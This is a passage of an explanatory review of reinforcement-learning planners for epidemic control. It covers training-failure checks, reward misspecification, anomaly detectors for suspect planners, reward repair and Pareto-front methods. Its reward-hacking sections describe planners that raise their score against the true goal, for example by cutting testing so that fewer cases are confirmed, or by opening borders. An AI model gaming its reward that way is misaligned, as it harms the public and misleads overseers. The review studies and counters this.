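The four plans led to similar numbers of infected people, especially after day 110. The third vaccinated the fewest people in total, and Beigi and colleagues recommend it where vaccine is scarce. But the actions available to the planner also differed between objectives. Under the first two, the planner can vaccinate only people outside quarantine. Under the third, it vaccinates people inside and outside quarantine at the same rate, and under the fourth, it sets a separate rate for each group. The third plan may therefore have saved vaccine because it reached people in quarantine, and the new penalty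 may have had little effect. The 2026 review by Liu and colleagues describes the four as different objective functions without mentioning that the actions differ, so readers could easily attribute the difference in vaccine use to the objective.

Only the first two objectives can be compared directly. The second reduced the number of susceptible people further, which Beigi and colleagues take as a sign that planners should count exposed people. A simpler explanation is that a penalty on exposed people works much like a higher penalty on infected ones, because people in the model stay exposed for about a week on average before they become infectious. It raises the penalty for disease relative to that for vaccine use, and a planner would respond by vaccinating more. A fair test would reduce $w_I$ when adding the new term, so that a typical outbreak received the same total penalty under both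 objectives. The paper doesn't list its weights, so readers can't make this correction.

The number of susceptible people is also a poor measure for comparing the plans, since neither objective includes it and any plan can lower it by using more vaccine. Scoring both plans on both objectives would have been more informative. The paper shows only one result for each objective, so readers cannot judge how much the plans would vary between training runs.

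### Telling the effect of an objective from a failure of training

The most convincing way to check a learned plan is to compare it with the best possible plan. Libin, Moonens and colleagues (2020), in *Deep reinforcement learning for large-scale epidemic control*, made this comparison for the school-closure planner described earlier, whose reward counts only infections. They searched every possible schedule for single districts, using a version of the model without randomness. For learning, they used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular policy-gradient method, and tested it in ten districts with two values of $R_0$ and three closure budgets. They trained five times for each of these 60 combinations, then ran the learned policies on 1,000 simulated outbreaks.

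The learned policies matched the best schedule in all 60 settings, although the researchers had tuned the training for only one district and one value of $R_0$. So if the plan changes when the budget increases from two weeks to six, the budget is almost certainly the reason.

Such a search is impossible for larger problems. When Libin and colleagues trained one planner to manage 11 neighbouring districts in Cornwall and Devon, they could only compare it with 11 planners trained separately. The joint planner prevented more infections. With an $R_0$ of 1.8, its reward was still rising when training stopped after 100,000 episodes, so more training might have increased its lead. If training under a second objective had stopped at the same point, the two plans could have differed partly because one objective was slower to learn.

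Comparing a plan with simple rules is the next best check, and it revealed a failure in the other part of the foot-and-mouth study, where Probert and colleagues had a planner choose which individual farms to cull. The reward deducted 100 points for each culled farm and 500 each time the outbreak flared up again from an undetected infection, and added one point for each animal left at the end. The stated aim was to end the outbreak as quickly as possible at the lowest cost, but the reward had no penalty for each extra day.

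With 30 farms and one cull a day, the planner scored better on average than culling at random, culling only infected farms, or culling the farms nearest to infected ones. In a version with two clusters of farms, it learned to cull the farms connecting them, which kept the disease out of the second cluster. With 120 farms and five culls a day, it did no better than culling only infected farms or the ones around them. Its score was still changing when training ended, and the problem had about $2\times10^{59}$ combinations of state and action.

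Training probably failed in the larger landscape, since the score had not settled and training had succeeded with 30 farms. The simple rule might instead have been close to the best possible plan there, but this is less likely. The failed planner still favoured large farms near infected ones, as the successful planner had with 30 randomly placed farms. The comparison with simple rules revealed the problem, but someone who looked only at the pattern of culling could have mistaken the planner's behaviour for the strategy that the objective calls for.

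In *Planning Multiple Epidemic Interventions with Reinforcement Learning*, Mai, Gupta and colleagues (2023) ran a broader test with two learning algorithms and one set of costs. They built six test problems by pairing each of three increasingly complex disease models with two lists of actions, a short one (masks and vaccination) and a longer one that added school and workplace closures. Bolshov and Chumachenko want the field to adopt common benchmarks of this kind. The objective was the total cost over a year in a population of two million, including $173 a day for each infectious person, $100,000 for each death and $1.80 a day for each person affected by a closure.

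The table gives the average cost over four seeds, in millions of dollars, for PPO and for soft actor-critic (SAC), another widely used method. The fixed "Lax" rule requires masks for everyone, vaccinates 70% of people within a year and closes nothing.

| Disease model | Actions | Lax rule | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three compartments | Masks, vaccines | 104.4 | 45.3 | 43.3 |
| Three compartments | Closures as well | 104.2 | 92.2 | 42.5 |
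| Vaccination and waning immunity | Masks, vaccines | 122.4 | 108.6 | 83.4 |
| Vaccination and waning immunity | Closures as well | 115.6 | 200.4 | 81.2 |
| Fifteen compartments | Masks, vaccines | 167.6 | 73.7 | 45.7 |
| Fifteen compartments | Closures as well | 166.6 | 176.7 | 46.2 |

A planner can ignore options it doesn't need, so adding closures should never raise the cost of the best plan. But with closures available, SAC's cost doubled in the simplest model and more than doubled in the most complex. In the model with waning immunity, even SAC's best seed cost $169 million, well above the Lax rule. The objective was the same throughout, so these are failures of training. Mai and colleagues had tuned SAC only on the simplest problem and suspect that each of the others needs its own tuning. PPO's costs hardly changed when closures became available, and its plans relied on masks and vaccines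 for about 150 days and then relaxed them.

A team that trained only SAC under two objectives could easily blame the second objective for a bad plan that actually resulted from a training failure. Repeating the training with another algorithm guards against this mistake. If two quite different algorithms reach the same plan under one objective and both switch to another plan under the second, a training failure is unlikely to explain the change.

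Small cost differences in the table are unreliable. The Lax rule never closes anything, so it should cost the same with either list of actions, but in the model with waning immunity it costs $122.4 million with one list and $115.6 million with the other. The paper does not explain this discrepancy. PPO costs $2.2 million less when closures are available, but that difference is smaller than the discrepancy, so it is not evidence that closures helped.

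The choice of simple rule to compare against matters too. Mai and colleagues also included an "Aggressive" rule that closes schools and workplaces completely for 120 days and halfway after that. It costs about $1.58 billion in the simplest model, nearly all of it for closures, which are poor value when masks cost five cents a day and can remove 80% of transmission. Almost any planner would beat it. A rule is a demanding baseline only if someone has tuned it for the same objective, for instance by trying many dates for lifting the mask mandate and keeping the cheapest.

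## Finding and correcting a plan that serves only its score

A planner can pass every check on its training and still produce a bad plan, because the plan with the highest reward may not be the one the authority wants. A *proxy* is a reward that stands in for the *true objective*, which is what the decision-maker cares about. *Reward hacking* means gaining a higher proxy score while doing worse on the true objective. It requires no intent to cheat, because the search looks for the highest-scoring plan, even if it is one the designer never considered.

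### When the planner controls the measurement

As in the earlier example, a planner that is scored on confirmed cases and controls testing can improve its score by finding fewer infections while more people catch the disease. Cutting the share of infections that testing finds from $c_1$ to $c_2$ improves the score unless infections grow by a factor of at least $c_1/c_2$. Halving that share, for example, improves the score unless infections at least double. With no testing, no cases are confirmed, so the score is perfect however many people are ill.

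The problem is easy to fix in a simulation, because the true number of infections is known. The designer can base the reward on that number and still give the planner only test results. The planner can then earn more reward by testing, since better information helps it reduce infections. A system that keeps learning during a real outbreak can't be rewarded this way, because nobody knows the true number. Dividing confirmed cases by the detection rate would give it, but the detection rate is also uncertain and changes with who gets tested. Regular tests of a random sample of the population, or hospital admissions, are safer measures because they don't fall when routine testing is cut.

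Eva, a reinforcement-learning system that Greece deployed in 2020 to choose which arriving travellers to test for COVID-19, also had a reward based on detected infections. But its reward rose with each infected traveller it found, so missing infections could only lower the score. If 2% of one group of travellers and 0.5% of another are infected, 1,000 tests would find about 20 infections in the first group or 5 in the second. Testing the first group gives a higher reward and keeps more infected people from entering unnoticed.

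Whether a reward is safe depends on which actions the planner can take, and the same reward would be dangerous if the planner also decided which borders to open. If it admitted 5,000 travellers from a place where 2% are infected and tested 1,000 of them at random, it would find about 20 infections and miss about 80. It would find none by keeping that border closed, so it would open the border to score higher.

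### Three kinds of flawed reward

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, carried out the first systematic study of reward hacking. They wrote nine proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting COVID-19 restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing an Atari game. They trained planners on each proxy and scored them on a true reward that they had also defined. They sorted the proxies' flaws into three kinds, shown here with epidemic examples.

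| Flaw | How the proxy differs from the true objective | Epidemic example |
|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | It includes the same outcomes with the wrong relative weights | Charging far too little for a day of lockdown |
| Ontological | It uses a different measure for the same concept | Confirmed cases in place of infections |
| Scope | It covers too small an area or too short a time | Counting infections only until day 100 |

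For the COVID-19 task, Pan and colleagues used a simulator that Kompella and colleagues had published in 2020. It uses a version of the SEIR model to simulate infections in a population based on that of Austin, Texas. Restrictions have five stages, from 0 (none) to 4 (strictest). Each day the planner receives test results, but not the true number of infections, and can raise the stage by one, lower it by one or leave it unchanged.

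Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, print two reward formulas from the study. The longer one is

$$r_t=-10\,C_t-0.1\left(\frac{s_t}{4}\right)^{1.5}-0.02\,|s_t-s_{t-1}|-P_t$$

where $C_t$ is the share of the population in a critical condition and $s_t$ is the stage of restrictions. The last term is a political penalty for tightening restrictions while few people are ill. On days when the planner raises the stage, it is

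$$P_t=10\left(\frac{\min(\rho_{t-1}-0.005,\;0)}{0.005}\right)^2$$

where $\rho_{t-1}$ is the share of the population that was infected, critically ill or dead the day before. On all other days it is zero. The shorter formula is identical except that it leaves out $P_t$. This matches the proxy that Pan and colleagues describe as ignoring political cost, so the longer formula is evidently the true reward.

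Pan and colleagues also tried a proxy that kept the political penalty but underweighted health. Planners trained on it did not lose true reward as their neural networks grew. This fits the hand calculations, in which the best plan often stays the same when a weight changes. Underweighting health still isn't safe in general, since a small change in one weight in the Italian study shifted the policy from suppression to mitigation.

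Omitting the political penalty lowered the true reward, and the size of the planner's network affected the result. Planners with larger networks restricted earlier in the outbreak and had higher proxy scores but lower true scores than those with smaller networks. The change came abruptly at a certain size. Better information had a similar, weaker effect. When Pan and colleagues raised the rate of random testing in the simulated population, the proxy score stayed about the same and the true score fell slightly, likely because more testing lets the planner detect an outbreak and impose restrictions before the public notices it.

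The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and for four of those five it fell abruptly. A designer who tests a reward on a small network may therefore see no problem, then train a larger network on the same reward and get a very different plan.

### Was the early lockdown a failure?

The traffic task used a high average speed as a proxy for the goal of short journeys. The larger networks learned to stop a car on the slip road so that it never joined the motorway. Other traffic no longer had to slow down for it, which raised the average speed, but the people in the stopped car never arrived.

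The COVID-19 plan, by contrast, would satisfy an official who cared only about health and the economy. The planner with the larger network acted early, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. This counts as reward hacking only because the researchers stipulated a true reward that penalises early action, so the judgement depends on whether that penalty is justified.

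The penalty is very large. The table shows how large it is when the planner tightens restrictions by one stage, and how many days at the strictest stage would lower the reward by the same amount.

| Share infected, critically ill or dead | Political penalty | Equivalent days at the strictest stage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 6.4 | 64 |
| 0.25% | 2.5 | 25 |
| 0.4% | 0.4 | 4 |
| 0.5% or more | 0 | 0 |

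The reward also deducts 10 points for a day on which the entire population is critically ill. Going from no restrictions to the strictest stage while 0.1% of people are infected incurs a political penalty of 25.6 points, more than the 19.2 points for spending the whole 192-day simulation at the strictest stage. In effect, the true reward rules out tightening until about half a percent of the population has been affected, almost regardless of how much illness early action would prevent, and few governments would accept that rule if it were stated explicitly.

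The formula also fits its purpose badly. It penalises tightening restrictions but not maintaining them, so a government could keep the strictest stage in force for months after the last infection without any political penalty. Because $\rho$ includes everyone who has died, the penalty also disappears permanently once deaths reach 0.5% of the population, even if nobody is still infected.

Pan and colleagues justify the penalty by saying that restrictions without clear signs of infection may cause unrest. That worry is reasonable, but a loss of compliance belongs in the simulation, as with frequent rule changes, so that the planner could weigh it against the benefit of acting early. The experiment is good evidence that leaving out a term can change the plan and that larger networks exploit the omission more fully, but it does little to show that early lockdowns are a mistake or that the planner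 did anything an authority would regret.

### Spotting a suspect plan

A real authority can't score a plan on its true objective if it has never written that objective down. Pan and colleagues therefore tested whether software could identify suspect planners by comparing them with a trusted planner, one whose behaviour people have checked and found acceptable, though not the best possible. For the COVID-19 task, the trusted planner had a small neural network.

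The software ran each unknown planner through 32 simulated outbreaks. On each simulated day, it measured how far apart the unknown and trusted planners' action probabilities were in the same situation. It summarised these daily distances by either their average or their range (the largest minus the smallest).

One of the researchers had labelled 13 COVID-19 planners by their true reward, six as problematic and seven as acceptable, which gives 42 pairs of one problematic and one acceptable planner. A useful detector should give the problematic planner the higher score in nearly all pairs. Two detectors based on the average distance did so in 19 and 25 pairs, about as many as guessing would. A third, based on the range, did so in 37.

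A planner that hacks this reward may behave normally on most days and differ sharply on the few days when it tightens restrictions, which would explain why the range worked better than the average. But with only 13 planners and three detectors, some of the advantage could be luck. On one of the traffic proxies, the range was right in only 57% of pairs. This kind of detector also flags any unusual plan, including one that is unusual because it is better, so officials can use it only to choose which plans to look at closely.

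### When a proxy can be trusted

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines when a proxy is completely safe, meaning that improving its score never lowers the return on the true objective. It calls a pair of rewards *hackable* if switching from one available policy to another can raise the return on one reward while lowering it on the other.

The four invented plans discussed earlier pass this test for infections and years of life lost. Their order from worst to best is the same for both: no measures, shielding the old, intermittent limits and long lockdown. But they fail the test if the authority may also choose between plans at random, because the earlier mixture of intermittent limits and no measures leads to fewer expected infections than shielding but far more expected years of life lost.

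Almost any proxy is hackable in this sense once all policies are available, including random ones. Each reward corresponds to a direction in the space of visit counts. If the proxy and the true reward point in even slightly different directions, some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true one. As *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) summarises the result, only a proxy equivalent to the true reward up to scaling is unhackable. The exception is a reward that gives every policy the same return, which is useless. Since no designer can expect to write the true objective exactly, the definition classes nearly every practical reward as hackable, including those that would lead to good plans.

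Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, modelled a person who cares about several things that all draw on shared resources, and a proxy reward that includes only some of them. They worked out conditions under which optimising such a reward for long enough makes the person worse off overall, with no limit to how much worse.

A small example shows why the damage may come late. Suppose an authority divides 100 staff between infection control and keeping schools running, and the value of each activity is the square root of the number of staff assigned to it. The proxy includes only the value of infection control.

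| Staff on infection control | Staff in schools | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 4.5 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

At first, the true value rises with the proxy score because infection control starts out short of staff. Past the halfway point, each further gain on the proxy takes more from schools than it adds to health. Someone who judged the proxy by its early results would conclude that it worked. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that letting people revise the proxy during optimisation can improve outcomes.

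Laidlaw and colleagues wanted a definition that separates reasonable proxies from plainly bad ones. They start from a *base policy*, an existing way of acting, such as what governments have done before. A reward counts as a proxy if it is positively correlated with the true reward across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that proxy earns less true reward than the base policy, so that an authority following it would have done better to carry on as before.

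Confirmed cases fit this definition well. If the base policy always finds 40% of infections, confirmed cases are exactly 0.4 times infections, so the two are perfectly correlated. But if the planner cuts testing, which the base policy never did, this relationship no longer holds. Correlation in past data therefore can't show that a reward is safe to optimise. This is consistent with Pan and colleagues' results, where the proxy and true rewards were positively correlated in every task except one traffic task, even when optimising the proxy did harm.

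### Keeping the plan close to past practice

If a proxy is reliable only in familiar situations, a designer can penalise the planner for leaving them. Laidlaw and colleagues proved how much protection this gives. Let $q$ be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy $\pi_0$. Let $J$ and $\tilde J$ be the true and proxy returns, expressed as averages per step, and let $\sigma$ and $\tilde\sigma$ be the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy. Then

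$$\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)}{\sigma}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{q}\left(\frac{\tilde J(\pi)-\tilde J(\pi_0)}{\tilde\sigma}-\sqrt{(1-q^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

for any policy $\pi$ that never does anything the base policy would never do. The quantity $\chi^2$ (chi-squared) measures how far the two policies' occupancy measures differ, with the visit counts scaled to add up to 1:

$$\chi^2=\sum_{s,a}\frac{\big(\eta_\pi(s,a)-\eta_{\pi_0}(s,a)\big)^2}{\eta_{\pi_0}(s,a)}$$

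Suppose the base policy spends 10% of its time in full lockdown with high infections and the new policy spends 20%. If we treat everything else as a single situation, $\chi^2$ is 0.11. With a correlation of 0.8, the new policy is sure to improve the true return if it improves the proxy return by more than 0.2 standard deviations. If the base policy had spent only 1% of its time in that lockdown situation and the new one 11%, $\chi^2$ would be 1.01 and the required improvement would be 0.6 standard deviations. The required improvement triples for the same shift of ten percentage points because the base policy provides much less evidence about how the proxy behaves in that situation.

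In the example of confirmed cases, $q$ is 1 and the square root is 0, so every improvement in the score is real. But the guarantee covers only policies that keep testing at 40%, because the base policy always tests at that rate.

During training, a second neural network learns to distinguish situations produced by the new policy from those produced by the base policy. The higher the probability it assigns to the new policy, the more reward the planner loses for being in that situation. A more common approach, often used for language models, penalises differences in the probability of each action, but this can miss large changes that build up over a long outbreak. A policy with a 1% chance of imposing a lockdown each day will have done so by day 50 in 39% of runs, compared with 64% for a policy with a 2% chance, although their daily probabilities differ by only one percentage point.

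Laidlaw and colleagues tested both approaches in Kompella and colleagues' simulator, again leaving the political penalty out of the proxy. Their base policy imitated a mixture of hand-written strategies and ones that governments had used during the pandemic. The table gives the median true return over five training runs. KL divergence, another measure of difference, rises less steeply than $\chi^2$ for situations that are rare under the base policy.

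| How the researchers obtained the policy | True return |
|---|---|
| Training on the true reward | −2.65 |
| Proxy, with a KL penalty on the states visited | −10.24 |
| Proxy, with a $\chi^2$ penalty on the states visited | −10.68 |
| Proxy, with a $\chi^2$ penalty on states and actions together | −11.17 |
| Proxy, with a KL penalty on states and actions together | −11.73 |
| Proxy, with a KL penalty on action probabilities | −12.20 |
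| Base policy | −12.26 |
| Proxy, with a $\chi^2$ penalty on action probabilities | −12.29 |
| Proxy alone | −29.57 |

The penalty on visited states prevented the hacking and improved a little on the base policy. Penalising action probabilities also prevented it, but left the planner performing about the same as the base policy. Even the best penalty gained only 2 of the 9.6 points that separate the base policy from a policy trained on the true reward. In theory, $\chi^2$ is the better choice, but KL did slightly better on visited states, so in this simulator it mattered more whether the penalty compared visited states or action probabilities than whether it used $\chi^2$ or KL.

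The figure of −29.57 doesn't measure how often an ordinary designer would run into hacking, because Laidlaw and colleagues adjusted the training settings to make sure it would occur without a penalty. The figure also depends on the questionable political term. If the returns are plain totals over 192 days, strictness and rule changes can account for at most 23 of the points lost. The rest must come from critical illness or the political term, and probably from the political term, because the proxy already penalises critical illness as heavily as the true reward does.

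This method doesn't require officials to answer any questions, but someone must supply a base policy that is already acceptable. Setting the strength of the penalty is harder. The theory gives a formula, but it requires the correlation with the true reward, which nobody can calculate without knowing the true reward. In the experiments, the researchers tried several strengths and reported the one with the best true return, which a real authority could not do. The penalty also discourages good new ideas along with bad ones. If every past government locked down late, a planner that must stay close to past practice will have trouble discovering that locking down early works better.

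### Repairing a reward by comparing outbreaks

An authority can correct the reward instead of restraining the planner. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) keep the designer's proxy and add a learned correction $g$ to it, a method they call Preference-Based Reward Repair.

Each round begins by training a planner on the current reward. The software then simulates outbreaks under this planner and under a reference policy, pairs them up, and asks a person which outbreak in each pair went better. From the answers it learns a new correction, and the next round starts with the corrected reward. The method assumes that people choose according to the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the probability of preferring outbreak $\tau_1$ to outbreak $\tau_2$ is

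$$P(\tau_1\succ\tau_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(\tau_1)-R(\tau_2))}}$$

where $R$ is the total true reward. Outbreaks with equal rewards get a coin toss, while a difference of 5 points produces the expected answer more than 99% of the time.

Many different corrections could explain the same answers. Suppose the proxy gives an outbreak with early restrictions −5 and the reference outbreak −8, but the official prefers the reference. The correction could lower the first score by more than 3 points or raise the second by more than 3. Raising the reference would teach the planner to copy it, faults included. The method therefore prefers to lower the score of the outbreak that the official liked less. Where the proxy already agrees with the official, it tries to leave both scores alone. In symbols, the software minimises

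$$\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}+\lambda_1\,\text{avg}\big[g(\tau_1)^2+g(\tau_2)^2\big]+\lambda_2\,\text{avg}\big[g(\tau_{\text{better}})^2\big]$$

where $\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}$ measures how badly the corrected reward predicts the answers. The first average runs over pairs that the proxy ranked correctly and the second over pairs that it ranked wrongly. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ shrink as correctly ranked pairs accumulate, so enough contrary evidence can override both preferences.

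In the pandemic simulator, each round used 79 outbreaks from the planner and 79 from the reference policy, and compared each planner outbreak with each reference outbreak, for a total of 6,241 comparisons. After two rounds, the repaired reward led to substantially better plans than the alternatives, which included learning a reward from scratch and correcting the proxy without the two extra terms. New planners trained on the final reward came close to the best achievable true return, and longer training improved them further. Their gain was much larger than the one achieved with Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty. The method also repaired a proxy that gave critical illness a twentieth of its proper weight, and it worked about as well when the reference policy was an untrained network.

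A computer, not an official, answered these questions, using the true reward with its political penalty included. At a minute each, the 6,241 comparisons in a round would take a person 104 hours. An authority could cut this to about 17 hours by sorting the 158 outbreaks involved from best to worst, which takes roughly 1,000 comparisons. That is still a lot to ask of a minister, and each comparison covers 192 days of infections and restrictions.

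Real people also make mistakes. In a simple grid-world test where a robot waters tomatoes, the method coped with slightly noisier answers. Its performance dropped when the noise doubled, which meant that pairs people had judged correctly 90% of the time were judged correctly only 75% of the time. The method also failed in this test when it started from a random reward, so the designer's proxy has to contain some information about the goal.

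The repair can also stop too early. Suppose the corrected reward selects plan B, which officials prefer to the reference plan, though they would like plan C even more. Every new comparison is between B and the reference, which the reward already ranks correctly, so the answers change nothing and the planner never tries C. Under strong assumptions, including error-free answers, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that once the plan stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy. That guarantee is very weak when the reference is an untrained network. A version of the method searches more widely for plans to compare, but it is impractical for rewards as complex as the pandemic simulator's and was not used in the experiments.

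### Writing a reward without running the simulator

Training a new planner in every round is slow, and some simulators need a lot of computing power. In September 2026, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues presented Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification (EARS), a method that learns a reward before anyone runs a simulation.

EARS begins with a conversation between two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator. They discuss what might matter in the task, drop whatever the simulator can't measure, and write a short program to calculate each remaining item, such as the share of people in a critical condition or the severity of restrictions. They also guess a likely range for each total.

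The software then generates outcomes by picking a random value for each item from that item's range. A question might be whether long, strict restrictions with few critical cases are better than looser restrictions with more critical cases. The two outcomes differ in at most two items, so that the question is easy to answer, and the software chooses the question whose answer is most uncertain given the answers so far. It learns a weight for each item from the answers, and the reward is the weighted sum of the items.

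To test the result, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared how the learned reward and the target reward ranked 500 simulated outbreaks. They used the Kendall correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The table shows the results for the pandemic formulas with and without the political penalty.

| Who answered the questions | Target with political penalty | Target without it |
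|---|---|---|
| A computer, using the target reward (2,000 questions) | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| The language model Gemini 3, given a very detailed description of the target | 0.32 | 0.71 |

A correlation of 0.94 means the two rewards put 97% of pairs of outbreaks in the same order, and 0.32 means 66%. For the target without the political penalty, EARS did somewhat better than a language model asked to write the reward directly from the same description, whose reward scored 0.58. With a less detailed description, like one an official might write, EARS scored 0.74 and direct writing scored 0.68.

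The political penalty was harder to recover both times. It depends on how many people are ill when restrictions tighten, and a weighted sum can express that only if the language models include it as a separate item in their opening conversation. If they don't, later questions can't add it. An official reading the list could notice the omission before answering any questions, which is an advantage over a correction hidden inside a neural network.

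The results in the top row may be too favorable. The target reward can score only outbreaks that were actually simulated, so the researchers built a stand-in to score invented ones and fitted it to the same 500 outbreaks they later used for the test. No people took part in the study, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether officials could give sensible answers about invented outcomes, some of which could never happen.

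A more serious gap is that the study didn't train any planners on the learned rewards, because training takes a lot of computation. The 500 test outbreaks came from planners at various stages of training on the target reward, so they show little of how a planner might exploit a faulty one. A reward based on confirmed cases would get a perfect score on a set of outbreaks in which testing never changed. Before relying on a reward from EARS, an authority would still have to train a planner on it and check what the plan does.

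## Offering decision-makers several plans

All of these repairs end with one reward and one plan. A designer can instead use *multi-objective reinforcement learning*, in which the learner receives several rewards after each step, such as one for infections and one for cost. Without settling on one set of weights first, the designer trains planners that balance these objectives in many ways, and the decision-maker chooses among them after seeing the expected results.

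### Plans that no other plan dominates

One plan *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The *Pareto front* consists of the plans that no available plan dominates. The table adds an invented fifth plan, a late lockdown, to the four from the earlier hand calculations.

| Plan | Infections | Cost | On the front? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No measures | 600,000 | 0 | Yes |
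| Shielding the old | 550,000 | $0.5 billion | Yes |
| Intermittent limits | 250,000 | $3 billion | Yes |
| Late lockdown | 300,000 | $4 billion | No, intermittent limits dominate it |
| Long lockdown | 20,000 | $10 billion | Yes |

An authority that cares only about infections and cost can reject the late lockdown without deciding how many dollars an infection is worth. It can't reject any of the other four plans without deciding this, because in any pair of them, the plan with fewer infections costs more.

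Training with many different weights would not find all four plans, because no weight on infections makes shielding the best one. In the hand calculations, only a random mixture of two other plans beat shielding, and an authority that won't decide by lottery whether to impose restrictions can't use that mixture.

Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé (2022), in *Pareto Conditioned Networks*, present a method that can find such plans. They consider only deterministic policies because, for example, the manager of a hydroelectric dam would not want a policy with some chance of emptying the reservoir, even if it were optimal. One of their tests was a simple game in which a submarine must use more fuel to reach more valuable treasure. The game's Pareto front has ten plans, but a weighted sum favours the two extremes over the compromises between them. A method that trained a separate policy for each set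 of weights found only the extremes, while the new method found all ten plans.

### How one network learns many plans

A Pareto Conditioned Network is a single neural network that receives a target along with the state. The target consists of the total the decision-maker wants for each objective and the number of steps left to reach those totals. For each action, the network outputs its confidence that the action leads to the target.

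Training begins with a few episodes of random actions. The software then labels each step with the totals that followed it. Suppose a planner halves leisure contacts with 13 weeks left, and those weeks bring 30,000 hospitalisations and 400 lost contacts per person. In the resulting training example, the inputs are the state, the 13 weeks left and those totals as the target, and the correct output is to halve leisure contacts. Episodes with bad results are also valid examples, because they show which actions led to those results. The network learns to predict the action from the inputs, much as an image classifier learns to predict a label from a picture.

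To find better plans, the software picks a result that no other recorded result dominates and makes the target slightly more ambitious on one objective. It then runs a new episode with this target and, after each step, subtracts what has already happened. If the target is 30,000 hospitalisations and the first week brings 2,000, the target for the remaining weeks is 28,000. A network that generalises well may come close to a result that isn't in its training data. The software adds the new episode to that data and repeats the cycle. Because storage is limited, it gives priority to episodes that are close to the front and unlike the others, so that the network can still produce the less common compromises.

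The method is vulnerable to luck. If reopening schools happens to go well in one random outbreak, the network learns to associate reopening with a good result, even though the result would usually be worse.

### Belgium's exit from lockdown

*Exploring the Pareto Front of Multi-Objective COVID-19 Mitigation Policies Using Reinforcement Learning* (Reymond, Hayes and colleagues, 2022) applies the method to a model that experts had used to study how Belgium could leave its first lockdown. The model has ten age groups and distinguishes mild, severe, hospitalised and intensive-care cases. Researchers had fitted it to hospital admissions and antibody surveys.

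The simulation starts on 1 March 2020 and imposes the real lockdown from 14 March to 4 May. The planner then takes over until the end of August. Each week it sets the share of normal contacts, from 0 to 1, allowed at work (including transport), at school and in leisure. During the lockdown these three shares were 0.2, 0 and 0.1. Contacts at home are never restricted, and schools are closed in July and August whatever the planner chooses.

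The planner has two objectives. The first is to minimise infections in some runs and hospitalisations in others. The second is to minimise the contacts people lose because of the restrictions.

The learned plans range from almost no restrictions to very strict ones. Plans in the middle keep hospital admissions roughly level and allow more contacts over the summer. Under the plan that minimises only hospitalisations, each person loses more than a thousand contacts in four months, or over eight a day. Even this plan eases restrictions on work and leisure from late July, when the outbreak has mostly faded.

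For comparison, the team ran 100 fixed plans, each with a constant level of restrictions. The learned plans dominated almost all of them, and some had over 20,000 fewer hospitalisations for the same number of lost contacts. This is good evidence that timing matters, but a constant level is a weak baseline. A rule that eased restrictions whenever admissions fell below a threshold would have been a harder test.

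A 2024 summary of the journal version (Reymond, Hayes and colleagues, *Exploring the Pareto front of multi-objective COVID-19 mitigation policies using reinforcement learning*) also reports results with a limit on how often each type of restriction could change. Even with only two changes per type, the learned plans dominated nearly all the fixed ones. The summary also describes a bend in the front near its strictest end, which suggests that the most extreme measures may not be needed to keep hospitalisations very low. An official who had chosen the weights in advance would have seen only one point on the front and could have missed the bend.

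Several plans on the front that were trained on hospitalisations lifted restrictions before the outbreak was over. Admissions were rising again when the simulation stopped at the end of August, so the totals included few of these new admissions. The network had also learned plans with similar totals that did not have this problem. On a chart of hospitalisations against lost contacts, the two kinds of plan would appear at almost the same point, so officials need to see how each outbreak develops over time, including after the last simulated day.

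The network also doesn't hit its targets exactly. In the model with randomness, plans missed their targets by an average of 0.024 on a scale where 1 is the full range of outcomes, or about 3,600 hospitalisations. Without randomness, the average miss was 0.007, or about 1,100 hospitalisations. (The paper's text swaps the two hospitalisation figures, which doesn't match the scores.) An official shouldn't put much weight on a difference of only 2,000 hospitalisations between two plans on the front.

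### What a lost contact measures

Reymond and colleagues use lost contacts as a proxy for lost quality of life. Unlike most of the income-based costs described earlier, this measure counts lost time with relatives and classmates, without requiring anyone to put a price on it.

Epidemiologists count contacts because contacts spread disease, but a contact's importance for transmission is a poor guide to its value to the people involved. Standing near a stranger on a bus and visiting a dying parent can each count as one contact. Adding up lost contacts also treats losing eight a day as equally bad for someone who normally has twenty and someone who has only eight. People who live alone lose more of their social life than people in large households, whose contacts at home continue. A planner that minimises the total number of lost contacts gives no priority to the few that matter most to each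 person.

The printed formula has a further problem. If $C_{ij}$ is the normal rate of contact between age groups $i$ and $j$, and $\hat C_{ij}$ is the rate under the restrictions, the social burden is

$$\sum_{i,j}(C_{ij}-\hat C_{ij})\,(S_iS_j+R_iR_j)$$

where $S$ and $R$ are the numbers of susceptible and recovered people. This counts lost contacts between two susceptible people or between two recovered people, but leaves out those between a susceptible person and a recovered one. If 20% of every age group has recovered and the rest are susceptible, the formula counts only 68% of the lost contacts ($0.8^2+0.2^2$). The same restrictions therefore seem less of a burden after a large outbreak than after a small one, which makes plans that let the disease spread look better than they should. The error would be easy to fix by counting contacts between all uninfected people.

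A designer could improve the measure by asking people how much different contacts matter to them, but their answers would be weights. Although the Belgian study doesn't weigh health against social life, its measure still has to weigh contacts against each other, and it counts them all equally.

### Updating the options during an outbreak

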